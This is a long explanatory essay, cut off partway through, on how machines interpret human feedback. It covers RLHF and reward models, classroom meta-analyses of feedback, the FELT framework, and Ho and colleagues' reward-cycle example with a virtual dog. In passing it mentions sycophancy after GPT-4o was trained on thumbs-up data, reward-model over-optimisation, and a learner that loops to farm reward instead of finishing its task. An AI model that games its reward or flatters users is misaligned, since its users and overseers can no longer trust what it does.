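# What human feedback signals mean beyond a numeric score of quality

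## How machines learn from human feedback, and four things a signal can mean

Many machine-learning systems, from household robots to chatbots, learn partly from people's reactions to what they do. A person watches the robot move or reads the chatbot's answer, then responds with a number, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a remark, or silence. Any such response is a *feedback signal*, and the person who gives it is the *rater*. The rater may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or someone deliberately teaching the machine. The machine usually receives the signal as a number, which its designers usually treat as a measure of how good the behaviour was.

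Human teachers use the same signals more loosely. A teacher who says "good" may be judging what a pupil has just done, but may also be pointing the pupil to the next step, keeping a discouraged pupil going, or expressing mild surprise that the pupil got so far. A machine that treats all of these as scores will sometimes learn the wrong thing, and the reason depends on how its learning algorithm uses the scores.

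### Reward, policy and discounting

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. For example, a robot might be in a corridor three squares long, with a charging dock on the right-hand square. The square it stands on is the *state*, and its possible *actions* are moving left and moving right. A *reward* is a number that the learning algorithm tries to maximize over time. Here the robot receives 1 for reaching the dock, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square", because a policy may give probabilities instead of a fixed choice.

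Most algorithms also give less weight to rewards that come later, which is called *discounting*. They multiply a reward that lies t steps in the future by γ to the power t, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a robot that starts on the left-hand square and moves right twice collects 0 and then 1, for a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that moves right, left, right and right again reaches the dock on its fourth move, for a total of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The algorithm therefore favours the direct route. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and no move from the left-hand square would be better than another.

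The first move to the right earns no reward, but it is the correct move because of where it leads. Researchers distinguish an action's reward from its *value*, the discounted total reward the learner can expect after taking it. In the example, the first move has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.9.

This distinction matters when a person supplies the numbers. Suppose a trainer presses a "+1" button as the robot takes its first step to the right. The trainer probably means that the step was correct, which is closer to a statement about value. An algorithm that records the press as reward treats it as the same kind of signal as the reward for reaching the dock. The *literal reading* of a signal treats it as the amount of reward that the last action earned.

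### How human signals enter learning

In the arrangement closest to the corridor example, the trainer watches the learner act and scores some or all of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of such signals, lists several forms: any value from −1 to 1, a plain +1 or −1, the labels "correct" and "wrong", or spoken praise such as "Bravo!". Trainers have delivered these signals through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity.

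When a task already has a reward R, some designers apply the literal reading by adding the human's number Rʰ to it and letting the algorithm maximise the sum, R + Rʰ. A press then affects more than the action that prompted it, because the algorithm also gives credit to the earlier actions that led there. The designers must also choose a number for silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which approval counted as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and no response as 0. Scoring silence as 0 gives it a fixed meaning that the trainer may not share.

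A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually comes after the learner has finished, and it applies to the whole output. Chatbot companies collect these ratings from users during everyday use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how they can be used in training. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. A rating like this contains very little information, because a user who gives a long answer a thumbs-down may object to one false sentence, the tone or the length.

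In the third arrangement, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. For simulated robots, the outputs have been clips of movement a second or two long; for language models, they are two answers to the same prompt. Raters often find this easier than writing a good answer or giving an absolute score. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but that developers have commonly reduced the reply to a binary signal before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same data. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

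A rater's choice between two answers does not show why the rater made it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. The example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human preferences. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that its information had a cut-off date, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The reason may have been the name, the caution or the fuller reply, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case. Many more comparisons could separate these explanations, provided that the name, the caution and the length vary independently across them.

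### RLHF, step by step

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a standard method for adapting language models to what people want, usually by learning from people's choices between outputs. RLHF systems are one kind of *reward learner*, a system that works out from human feedback what it should aim for. RLHF usually has three stages.

First, developers further train a model that can already predict text on good example answers, many of them written by people. This gives the model a basic ability to follow instructions. Second, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers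 more likely.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, with choices, which raters actually make. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A rater should then choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. In training, developers work backward from the raters' choices, adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If raters chose A over B in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the model had only that pair to fit, the difference in scores would settle near 2.2.

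An answer with a score of 2 should beat a rival with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result because, as Liu and colleagues explain, choices between pairs reveal only differences in reward. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not mean that an answer is good.

The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so a language model trained hard enough to raise its score may produce answers that score well without being any better. In the third stage, developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average score minus τ times this distance, where τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty.

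Discounting is mostly irrelevant in this setting. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends when the score arrives, so there are no later rewards to discount. This makes RLHF less prone than a robot in a corridor to mistakes about sequences of actions, but the meaning of each choice is just as uncertain. One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also use feedback from other AI models, and automatic checks where a program can verify the answer.

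### The signal as a noisy measurement

Scoring behaviour as it happens, giving a thumbs up or down, and choosing between two answers are different tasks for the rater, but designers commonly treat all the resulting signals as imperfect measurements of one underlying quantity. Liu and colleagues state directly that, in RLHF, every answer has an unobserved reward that measures its quality, and that comparisons give indirect evidence of this reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the accompanying view of error, in which each label is a noisy sample of a stable probability that people prefer one answer to the other, so individual raters' noise averages out with enough labels. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), safety classifiers and evaluation benchmarks rest on much the same assumption, and developers seldom test it. That paper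 cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters in their methods sections.

The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of error. If a tutor marks essays out of ten and is sometimes a mark too harsh and sometimes a mark too kind, the average of a hundred marks will be close to the quality of the work. But if the tutor adds two marks whenever a student seems ready to give up, the tutor is also using those marks to encourage persistence. Averaging more of them then gives a more precise estimate of something other than the quality of the work.

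Pairwise comparison removes part of this problem. A rater's generosity has no effect on the result if it applies equally to both answers, because adding the same amount to r(A) and r(B) leaves the difference unchanged. Generosity towards one kind of answer still affects the result, as does a preference based on who seems to have written the answer.

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) still treat feedback as a measurement, but one that depends on what the rater knows, how tired they are, what the interface allows, and what state the learner is in. They think current RLHF systems often leave this context out of the model. They also concede that there may be no true reward to estimate where judgement is subjective. Other critics go further. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, for example, Ghafouri, Choi and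 colleagues (2026) doubt that many of the recorded answers are preferences at all.

### What the rater wants the learner to understand

A rater's *communicative intent* is what the rater wants the learner to understand from the signal. People infer this intent constantly and with little effort. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The pupil correctly subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, but then subtracts 3 instead of dividing by it and writes x = 12. The teacher looks at the page and says "good".

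Hardly any pupil would take the remark literally, as a reward for the attempt and a reason to produce more like it, mistake included. At least four other interpretations are more plausible, and each calls for a different change.

*Evaluation* marks a past action as right or wrong. If the teacher was judging the pupil's choice to subtract 5, the pupil should use that step in similar equations, but has no reason to repeat it just to hear "good" again.

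*Guidance* is about what to do next. If "good" meant "yes, now carry on from 3x = 15", the pupil should change the next step but doesn't need to reassess the earlier ones.

*Encouragement* is meant to keep the learner trying, however good or bad the last action was. It should help the pupil persist with the problem without making them more likely to write x = 12.

*Expectation* is the rater's belief about what the learner can or will do. The rater judges the answer against that belief, so "good" means "better than I thought you would manage". The learner should build on whatever has improved since the last attempt, without concluding that the answer is now good enough.

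These meanings can overlap. The teacher may use a single word both to approve of the first step and to urge the pupil to keep going. Some of these distinctions have counterparts in machine learning research. Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" for information about future actions and "feedback" for information about past ones, and they distinguish a judgment alone from a correction, which also supplies the right action. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) notes that a human's reward can evaluate what a robot has done or guide what it does next. Something similar to expectation appears in models where feedback depends on the learner's current policy, so the same action can earn strong praise when it is new and none once it is routine.

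A person in the classroom can interpret the teacher's feedback using the teacher's face, the half-finished equation and months of acquaintance, but a machine typically gets only a number such as +1. Zhang and colleagues call interpreting such signals correctly one of the main challenges for machines that learn from them. Designers have often programmed a fixed meaning for each signal, although some researchers have built learners that try to infer it. A fixed meaning is easy to implement and check, but it requires every rater to use the signal as the designer imagined. A rater who says "good" to encourage the learner after a mistake will train it to repeat the mistake.

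## Kinds of classroom feedback and how much each helps

Researchers have spent decades measuring how different kinds of feedback affect pupils, and a designer who wants a better signal than "+1" might reasonably start with their results. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) gives the best-known classification. It defines feedback as information about a person's performance or understanding. In its model, the main purpose of feedback is to narrow the gap between what the learner can do now and a goal.

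"The Power of Feedback" (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) argues that effective feedback answers three questions. "Where am I going?" is about the goal and what would count as reaching it. "How am I going?" is about progress so far, often compared with an expected standard or with the learner's earlier work. "Where to next?" is about what to do to make better progress.

A teacher can answer each question at four levels. The pupil in the earlier example reached 3x = 15 and then wrote x = 12. At the *task* level, the teacher comments on the work itself: "12 is wrong." At the *process* level, the teacher comments on the method: "The 3 multiplies x, so divide to undo it." At the *self-regulation* level, the teacher comments on how pupils monitor and direct their own work: "You know how to check a solution, so put 12 back into the equation." At the *self* level, the teacher judges the person, as in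 "You are a great student", and the pupil learns nothing about the equation.

Hattie and Timperley consider feedback at the self level, which is about the pupil as a person, the least effective. They think remarks about process and self-regulation help most with deep understanding. Remarks about the task can also be powerful, but only if pupils use them to improve their methods, and any gain is often limited to the questions the teacher commented on. Teachers also mix levels, as in "Good boy, that is correct", where the praise makes the information about the answer less effective.

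This model sorts remarks by what they contain, whereas evaluation, guidance, encouragement and expectation are things a teacher may intend. The two schemes partly overlap. "How am I going?" is close to evaluation, "where to next?" is close to guidance, and expectation is part of the standard against which the teacher measures progress. No question in the model corresponds to encouragement, which is usually praise for the person but can also be a remark about effort. A bare "good" would fit several places in the model, so classifying remarks by content can't settle what the teacher meant.

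### What an effect size measures

Studies of feedback use different tests, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale before comparing them. The usual measure is the *effect size* d:

d = (average of the feedback group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around their average. If the comparison group averages 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and the feedback group averages 64.8, then d is 4.8/10, or 0.48.

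Effect sizes are easier to picture as ranks. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average pupil in the feedback group scores higher than 50% of the comparison group when d is 0, 59% when it is 0.24, 68% when it is 0.48, and 84% when it is 0.99. These percentages describe the average pupil, and some pupils may do worse with feedback than without it.

The same improvement can produce very different effect sizes. A gain of five points gives a d of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20, and a d of 1 if it is 5. Studies of pupils with similar abilities therefore tend to report larger effects than studies of mixed groups. Effects also tend to be larger when the comparison group normally receives no feedback than when its teacher already comments on pupils' work.

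### From 0.79 to 0.48

A *meta-analysis* pools the effect sizes from many studies of one question. Hattie and Timperley combined the results of 12 existing meta-analyses, covering 196 studies, and reported an average effect of 0.79 for feedback on achievement. This is about twice the 0.40 that Hattie had earlier found for a typical influence on schooling. In a larger collection of 74 meta-analyses, the averages differed greatly by kind of feedback. Cues, which are hints that help a pupil rule out wrong ideas and show where to search next, had an effect of 1.10, compared with 0.37 for corrective feedback, 0.20 for punishment and 0.14 for praise.

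These numbers are not reliable to two decimal places. The averages in the table that accompanies the 0.79 have a simple mean of about 0.53, so the 0.79 must come from a different weighting or a different set of results. The categories also overlap. Hattie and Timperley list corrective feedback at 0.37, but elsewhere they call it powerful, citing three meta-analyses with averages between 0.74 and 1.13. Those meta-analyses combined it with cues, reinforcement or pupils' participation.

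Hattie later returned to the original studies with two colleagues in *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which collected 994 effect sizes from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative, meaning the group with feedback did worse. A few effects were implausibly large. An earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward had reported an effect of 11.98 for one classroom study, which would put its average pupil almost twelve standard deviations above the comparison group. Wisniewski and colleagues could not find the source of that number. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. They attribute most of the difference from the earlier average of 0.79 to the studies they had excluded, some for lack of statistical detail and others because they had no educational setting or measured no learning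 outcome.

They then compared three kinds of feedback. *Reward or punishment* attaches a pleasant or unpleasant consequence to behaviour and conveys very little else. *Corrective feedback* typically tells pupils whether they were right and gives them the correct answer. *High-information feedback* also helps pupils with self-regulation, such as monitoring their attention, emotions or motivation. In discussing the results, they describe it more broadly, as feedback that helps pupils understand why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

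| Kind of feedback (Wisniewski and colleagues) | Number of effects | Average d | Confidence interval | Share of comparison group that the average pupil outscores | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% | 69% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% | 81% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% | 74% |

The confidence interval, 0.82 to 1.15, shows how precisely the studies locate the average effect. An I² of 74% means that an estimated 74% of the variation in results among the high-information studies goes beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. Effects in individual classrooms vary much more than the average does, so a teacher who adopts high-information feedback can't count on an effect within that interval.

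Publication bias probably inflates the results as well. Effects in journal articles averaged 0.49, against 0.36 in dissertations, which students must usually submit whatever they find. Wisniewski and colleagues also plotted each effect against the size of its study. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel. Only the journal results were lopsided, as one would expect if journals receive or accept fewer studies with disappointing results. Studies that tested the same pupils before and after averaged 0.63, against 0.42 for studies with a separate comparison group, probably in part because pupils improve over time anyway.

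The ranking by kind has other weaknesses. It uses only 319 of the remaining 959 effects, and the authors classified studies from their abstracts. The three groups also consist of different studies, with different pupils, subjects and tests. If researchers who offered detailed feedback also spent more time teaching, some of the 0.99 effect would be due to the extra teaching.

Hattie and Timperley describe a few experiments that compare several kinds of feedback at once. In a 1958 study by Page, covering 74 classrooms, pupils who received short written comments improved their test scores more than pupils who received only grades. Butler found in 1988 that comments alone led to learning gains, but that marks alone, praise, and comments with a mark did not. Adding a mark seems to have cancelled the benefit of the comments.

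Longer feedback can also be worse, as Kulhavy and colleagues found in a 1985 experiment. Students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Some then saw only the correct answer, while others also saw explanations of why the other options were wrong. The first group did better on the later test. The experimenters suggested that discussing the wrong options may have made them easier to remember. Feedback seems to help when it contains information the learner can use, and longer feedback does not always contain more of it.

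### Where feedback directs attention

Part of the case against praise comes from an older analysis that included many studies done outside classrooms. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that feedback made performance worse. Later authors often quote other numbers. For example, Hattie and Timperley give 470 effects with an average of 0.38, of which 32% were negative.

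Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback had an average effect of 0.43 when it supplied the correct solution and 0.25 when it did not. In their version of the table, Hattie and Timperley label the same two rows "'Tis correct" and "'Tis incorrect", and they conclude that feedback works better when it concerns right answers than wrong ones. The original comparison was about whether learners received the solution, so it gives no reason to prefer feedback on right answers.

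Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback often fails because of how it changes what people attend to. People may focus on the details of doing the task, on how well it is going and how hard to try, or on wider concerns that include the self. Feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and closer to the self. A pupil who hears "you came 28th out of 30" may think about the ranking, classmates and parents, and have little attention left for the algebra. *Feedback Interventions* calls feedback a double-edged sword in a shorter account of their work.

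Several of their comparisons fit this explanation. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise. The average was 0.08 when feedback seriously threatened self-esteem and 0.47 when the threat was small. Feedback designed to discourage people lowered performance, with an effect of −0.14. Feedback about what had changed since the last attempt, which keeps attention on the task, had an average effect of 0.55. Feedback from a computer averaged 0.41, compared with 0.23 from other sources, perhaps because it makes people worry less about being judged.

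According to the theory, feedback can also be too narrow. In one experiment that Hattie and Timperley cite, students used the programming language LOGO to rotate a "turtle" on a computer screen. Immediate, specific feedback on every attempt kept them from building a sense of how far each command turned it. With less feedback, they adopted better strategies.

All these comparisons are between studies, so they have the same weakness as the ranking by Wisniewski and colleagues. For example, studies that used praise may also have used harder tasks. Task difficulty mattered, since the average effect was 0.03 on very complex tasks and 0.55 on simple ones, and Kluger and DeNisi acknowledge that the task's influence is still poorly understood. Experiments that vary the wording of praise but keep the task the same are a better test of the effect of praise, and the discussion of encouragement covers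 them.

### Newer reviews

Reviews with stricter rules have found smaller effects. The EPPI-Centre, a London group that specialises in systematic reviews, published *The impact of Feedback on student attainment* in 2021 for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that advises schools. The reviewers included only studies in which feedback was the whole intervention, not part of a programme with extra teaching. They found 51 such studies published since 2000, with about 14,400 pupils aged 5 to 18, and 40 of the studies assigned pupils at random. When the reviewers excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the average effect was a Hedges' g (a version of d corrected for small samples) of 0.17, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.25. The average pupil with the added feedback would outscore about 57% of the comparison group.

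Many of the comparison pupils were getting their school's usual feedback. The 0.17 therefore partly measures the benefit of changing or adding to that feedback, and it does not mean that feedback is nearly useless.

The ranking of the kinds of feedback has held up better than the size of their effects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German research summary for teachers, reports figures from a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues on learning with technology. Telling learners only whether they were right had an effect of 0.23, giving the correct answer 0.36, and giving an explanation 0.69. Feedback about how learners plan and monitor their own work had an effect of 0.52. Each figure comes from 7 to 14 studies, so the difference between the top two may be due to chance, but both are well above the effect of telling learners only whether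 they were right. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, by Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally.

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in learning between feedback from AI and feedback from people. The estimate was 0.25 in favour of AI, but the interval, −0.11 to 0.60, is too wide to show that the two are equally good. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better*, a 2026 meta-analysis of automated comments on students' writing, found no significant effects of ChatGPT feedback. Across the tools it reviewed, little of what students learned carried over to new writing tasks.

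Researchers still lack a good explanation for the effects of feedback. In *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, Daumiller and Meyer (2025) treat when, why and for whom feedback works as open questions.

### Does the evidence apply to machines?

Pupils learn more from explanations than from marks or praise. Applying this finding to machines suggests that designers should collect explanations from raters instead of scores and give praise little weight, but that inference depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

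The safest conclusion is that information helps any learner that can use it. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the learner picks the wrong one. Telling the learner "wrong" leaves three possibilities, while "the answer is C" leaves one. An explanation of why it is C may also help the learner answer other questions. This does not depend on human psychology, but the learner must be able to take in the message, and many learning systems cannot. A robot that accepts only +1 and −1 gains nothing from a sentence about its grip unless someone first translates the sentence into numbers. A language model can read the sentence, but standard RLHF does not ask raters to write one.

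Classroom effect sizes depend on how pupils respond to feedback as well as on the feedback itself, so a signal with little effect on pupils will not necessarily have little effect on a machine. Hattie and Timperley point out that pupils can accept, modify or reject feedback, and may respond to a discouraging comment by lowering their goals. Their attention also varies, and feedback tends to have the most effect when they were confident in a wrong answer, because they then spend longer studying the question.

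An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm does not filter feedback this way, so the effect of 0.14 for praise in classrooms does not show that praise is harmless in training data. If feedback is taken literally, a remark that would barely affect a pupil can change a machine's behaviour as much as a considered judgement.

Hattie and Timperley argue that praise fails because it contains little information about the task and turns attention towards the self. The lack of information is just as much a problem for a machine. The turn towards the self requires a learner that cares how it looks to others, and nothing in a rule for updating probabilities corresponds to embarrassment or pride. A language model trained on human writing might imitate such reactions in conversation, but we would need experiments on models, rather than classroom studies, to find out whether they interfere with its learning.

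High-information feedback, as Wisniewski and colleagues define it, includes help with attention, emotions and motivation. If some of its large effect comes from pupils feeling more capable and trying harder, a learner without those states would get less from the same message. Hattie and Timperley cite research by Van-Dijk and Kluger in which positive feedback, compared with negative feedback, raised motivation for tasks people wanted to do and lowered it for tasks they had to do. It is hard to say which kind of task a reward-maximising program is doing, or whether the distinction applies to it at all.

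In education research, "reward" usually means a sticker, prize or privilege, which a pupil may not want. Hattie and Timperley doubt that such rewards even count as feedback, because they contain so little information about the task. A learning algorithm maximises its numerical reward by design, so the weak results for classroom rewards don't show how well numerical rewards train machines.

The effect sizes also don't transfer to models, so an effect of 0.99 in schools can't be used to predict how many more questions a model would answer correctly. An effect size (d) is the improvement divided by the spread of pupils' scores. Ten copies of one model, trained in nearly the same way, may have almost identical scores, and dividing even a small improvement by that small spread would produce a very large d.

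The biggest gap is that effect sizes measure how feedback affected pupils, not what the teacher meant by it, and a machine needs information about the rater's intent to interpret a signal. One teacher might say "well done" to confirm a right answer, while another says it to console a pupil who got the answer wrong. If neither remark changes later test scores, a meta-analyst may record both as praise with no effect. But a machine must distinguish between them, because only the first is evidence that the answer was good.

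To tell the two apart, the machine would need data on how often people use "well done" for each purpose, and in what circumstances. Studies that observe teachers come closer to providing this than studies that measure achievement. Hattie and Timperley cite a close study of 65 teachers that found praise was their most common form of feedback. They also report that teachers give more praise to pupils they see as weak. If raters treat machines the same way, frequent praise could be a sign of poor performance. Research on teachers' expectations examines this possibility more directly.

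The classroom evidence is therefore a good reason for designers to collect corrections and explanations wherever a system can use them, though it does not show how to interpret a thumbs-up.

### FELT, a classroom framework for language models

In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) make the main attempt to bring this research into machine learning. Their framework, FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task), draws on 15 influential models of feedback in education. They begin with the criticism that designers of written feedback for language models have relied on intuition about what is useful. They also argue that a choice between two answers gives the model little information about how to improve either one.

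Each part of FELT has a counterpart in machine learning. The *task* includes its difficulty, instructions, and whether it has a fixed set of correct answers. The *learner* is the language model, including what it already knows and how it takes in feedback, which may be through further training or a comment in the prompt. *Errors* are a separate part because a guess and a systematic mistake in reasoning call for different responses. *Feedback* includes its source, timing, and content.

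Borges and colleagues give most attention to the content of feedback, which they divide into four types. In the earlier example, a model named Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa. Replying "That name is wrong" describes the *learner's status*. "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" gives the *goal*, which is the correct answer or an example solution. "Check a recent source before naming someone in office" is *procedural* because it gives a step for the next attempt. "The National Assembly elects the president" is *peripheral* because it adds background without assessing or correcting the answer.

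Any of these messages can also vary along ten dimensions: its level of detail, how much of the answer it covers, how much of the target it covers, whether the learner can act on its instructions, how much of it is new to the learner, whether it is positive or negative, its criteria, its purpose, its style, and whether it uses more than one medium. When Borges and colleagues sorted earlier work on language models by type of content, they found 13 papers that described the learner's status and only three that supplied the goal. Researchers had often treated very different messages as interchangeable. For example, a request for step-by-step reasoning is an instruction about procedure, while a request for a relevant and readable answer only clarifies the task.

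FELT is a plan for experiments. Its authors expect all ten dimensions to affect how models respond, but they tested none of them. They propose comparing the results of giving models different types of feedback. They also propose asking a model to reflect on its answer before it receives feedback, so that it can learn from a judgement on the reflection too. Much of the education research behind the framework comes from English-speaking settings, and the authors do not know whether the same message would work equally well in another language. Experiments that give language models written feedback have begun to fill some of these gaps, mostly for guidance.

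Borges and colleagues exclude the learner's emotions, motivation, openness to feedback and the self level from their framework, arguing that these do not currently apply to language models. They also doubted that the models of the time could process feedback about their own thinking. That doubt is now outdated, because current models routinely check and revise their work. Leaving out emotion is easier to defend, because designers have no reason to assume that a model needs encouragement.

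FELT allows a feedback message two purposes, improving the learner's performance or clarifying the task. The paper mentions that a teacher may also want to manage a student's emotions and motivation, but it sets that purpose aside for language models. Raters may still try to encourage a model, however. If a user reads a weak first draft and writes "great start, keep going", a designer using FELT would have to record the remark as positive feedback on the draft, because the framework has no category for encouragement.

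## Evaluation: a comment on an action or a quantity to maximise

A machine can use a mark of right or wrong in two ways, even though evaluation seems the easiest of the four meanings for it to handle. It can treat +1 as a comment that the move was correct, or as a reward to collect as often as possible. When a task takes several steps, these two interpretations of the same feedback can lead to very different behaviour.

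### Two learners

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes both kinds of learner mathematically and tests which kind people's feedback suits. In its running example, the owner of a dog called Fido wants him to follow a path to the house and keep out of the flowerbeds. After each step, the owner gives feedback f, which ranges from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats).

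The *reward-maximising* learner uses the literal reading. It gives an action a in state s the value

Q(s, a) = f₀ + max_π E[γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …]

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for later steps, discounted by γ. E is the average over possible outcomes, and max_π means the learner will follow whichever policy collects the most feedback from then on. In each state, the learner chooses the action with the highest Q.

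The *action-signalling* learner uses feedback as evidence about the *target policy*, π*, which is the behaviour the owner wants. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities as evidence arrives:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π*) is the probability of a policy before any feedback. Each later factor is the probability that an owner who wanted π* would give that feedback for that action in that state. The owner's feedback raises the probability of policies that would explain it, and the learner chooses the action most likely to be correct.

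The formula needs a rule for how owners give feedback. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues used 1/(1 + exp(−2f)) for a correct action and 1/(1 + exp(2f)) for an incorrect one, where f is the feedback. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Feedback of +1 gives 0.88 if the action was correct and 0.12 if it was not, so it is strong evidence that the action was correct. Feedback of 0 gives 0.5 in both cases, so it is not evidence either way.

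This learner also depends on a fixed meaning, so if Fido's owner praises a wrong turn to keep him cheerful, both learners go astray.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) had already argued that evaluation works best when the learner treats it as information about an action's value. In one of its examples, a mentor praises a student called Allen for writing short, clear sentences. Allen does not care for them at first, but still writes them years later, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A learner who wrote that way only to collect praise should stop once the praise ends. The example is suggestive, but habit or praise from other readers could also explain it. A machine whose training has ended will also keep its behaviour without further reward, whether it treated feedback as information or as a reward to collect.

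### A positive reward cycle

Suppose Fido is on the last tile before the house. His owner gives +1 for a step towards the house, +1 for entering it, and −0.5 for stepping back. Entering ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If Fido enters, he collects 1. He could instead step back, step forward again, and repeat this for ever. Call the total value of shuttling V. Fido first receives −0.5, then +1 one step later, and after two steps he is on the same tile with the same prospects:

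V = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × V

This gives 0.19V = 0.4, so V is about 2.1. A reward-maximising Fido never enters the house, even though his owner has rewarded every correct step and punished every wrong one. Even a dog with limited time would delay entering, because one trip back and forth before going in is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21.

A *positive reward cycle* is a sequence of actions that returns an agent to its starting state with a net gain of reward. Ng, Harada and Russell described such cycles in 1999, and Ho and colleagues report that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake.

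The action-signalling learner gains nothing from the loop. From the last tile it can enter the house, turn back or walk into the garden, and at first it might assign each the same probability of being correct. If it turns back and receives −0.5, the probability that turning back is correct falls from 33% to about 16%. The +1 for stepping forward again does not raise that probability, because it is evidence about the correct action on the previous tile, where that step began. If the learner then enters the house and receives +1, the probability that entering is correct rises to about 84%.

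The owner of a reward-maximising dog would have to set the numbers differently. With a penalty of p for stepping back, shuttling is worth (0.9 − p)/0.19, which falls below 1 once p exceeds 0.71. The owner could instead lower the reward for a step towards the house below about 0.77. Raising the reward for entering above 2.1 would also work, but the scale stops at 1.

A designer could also lower γ so that the learner gives less weight to future rewards. With the original rewards, shuttling stops being worthwhile when γ is below about 0.82. At γ = 0 the two learners choose the same actions, but a learner that ignores future rewards cannot use a later success to work out which earlier steps were good.

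A net gain does not always make a loop worth repeating. With a penalty of 0.8, one trip back and forth still yields a net reward of 0.1, but Fido does better by entering. Ho and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition when they prove that cycles prevent learning. If the feedback rule stays fixed and some loop yields more reward than the target behaviour, a reward-maximising learner will not settle on the target, because it settles on whatever yields the most reward.

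### How people train a virtual dog

To see what people do, Ho and colleagues turned the garden into a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

In the first experiment, 39 online participants watched 24 dogs take one step each, and together the steps covered every possible move. Participants responded to each step on a slider marked with a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and treats. Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises.

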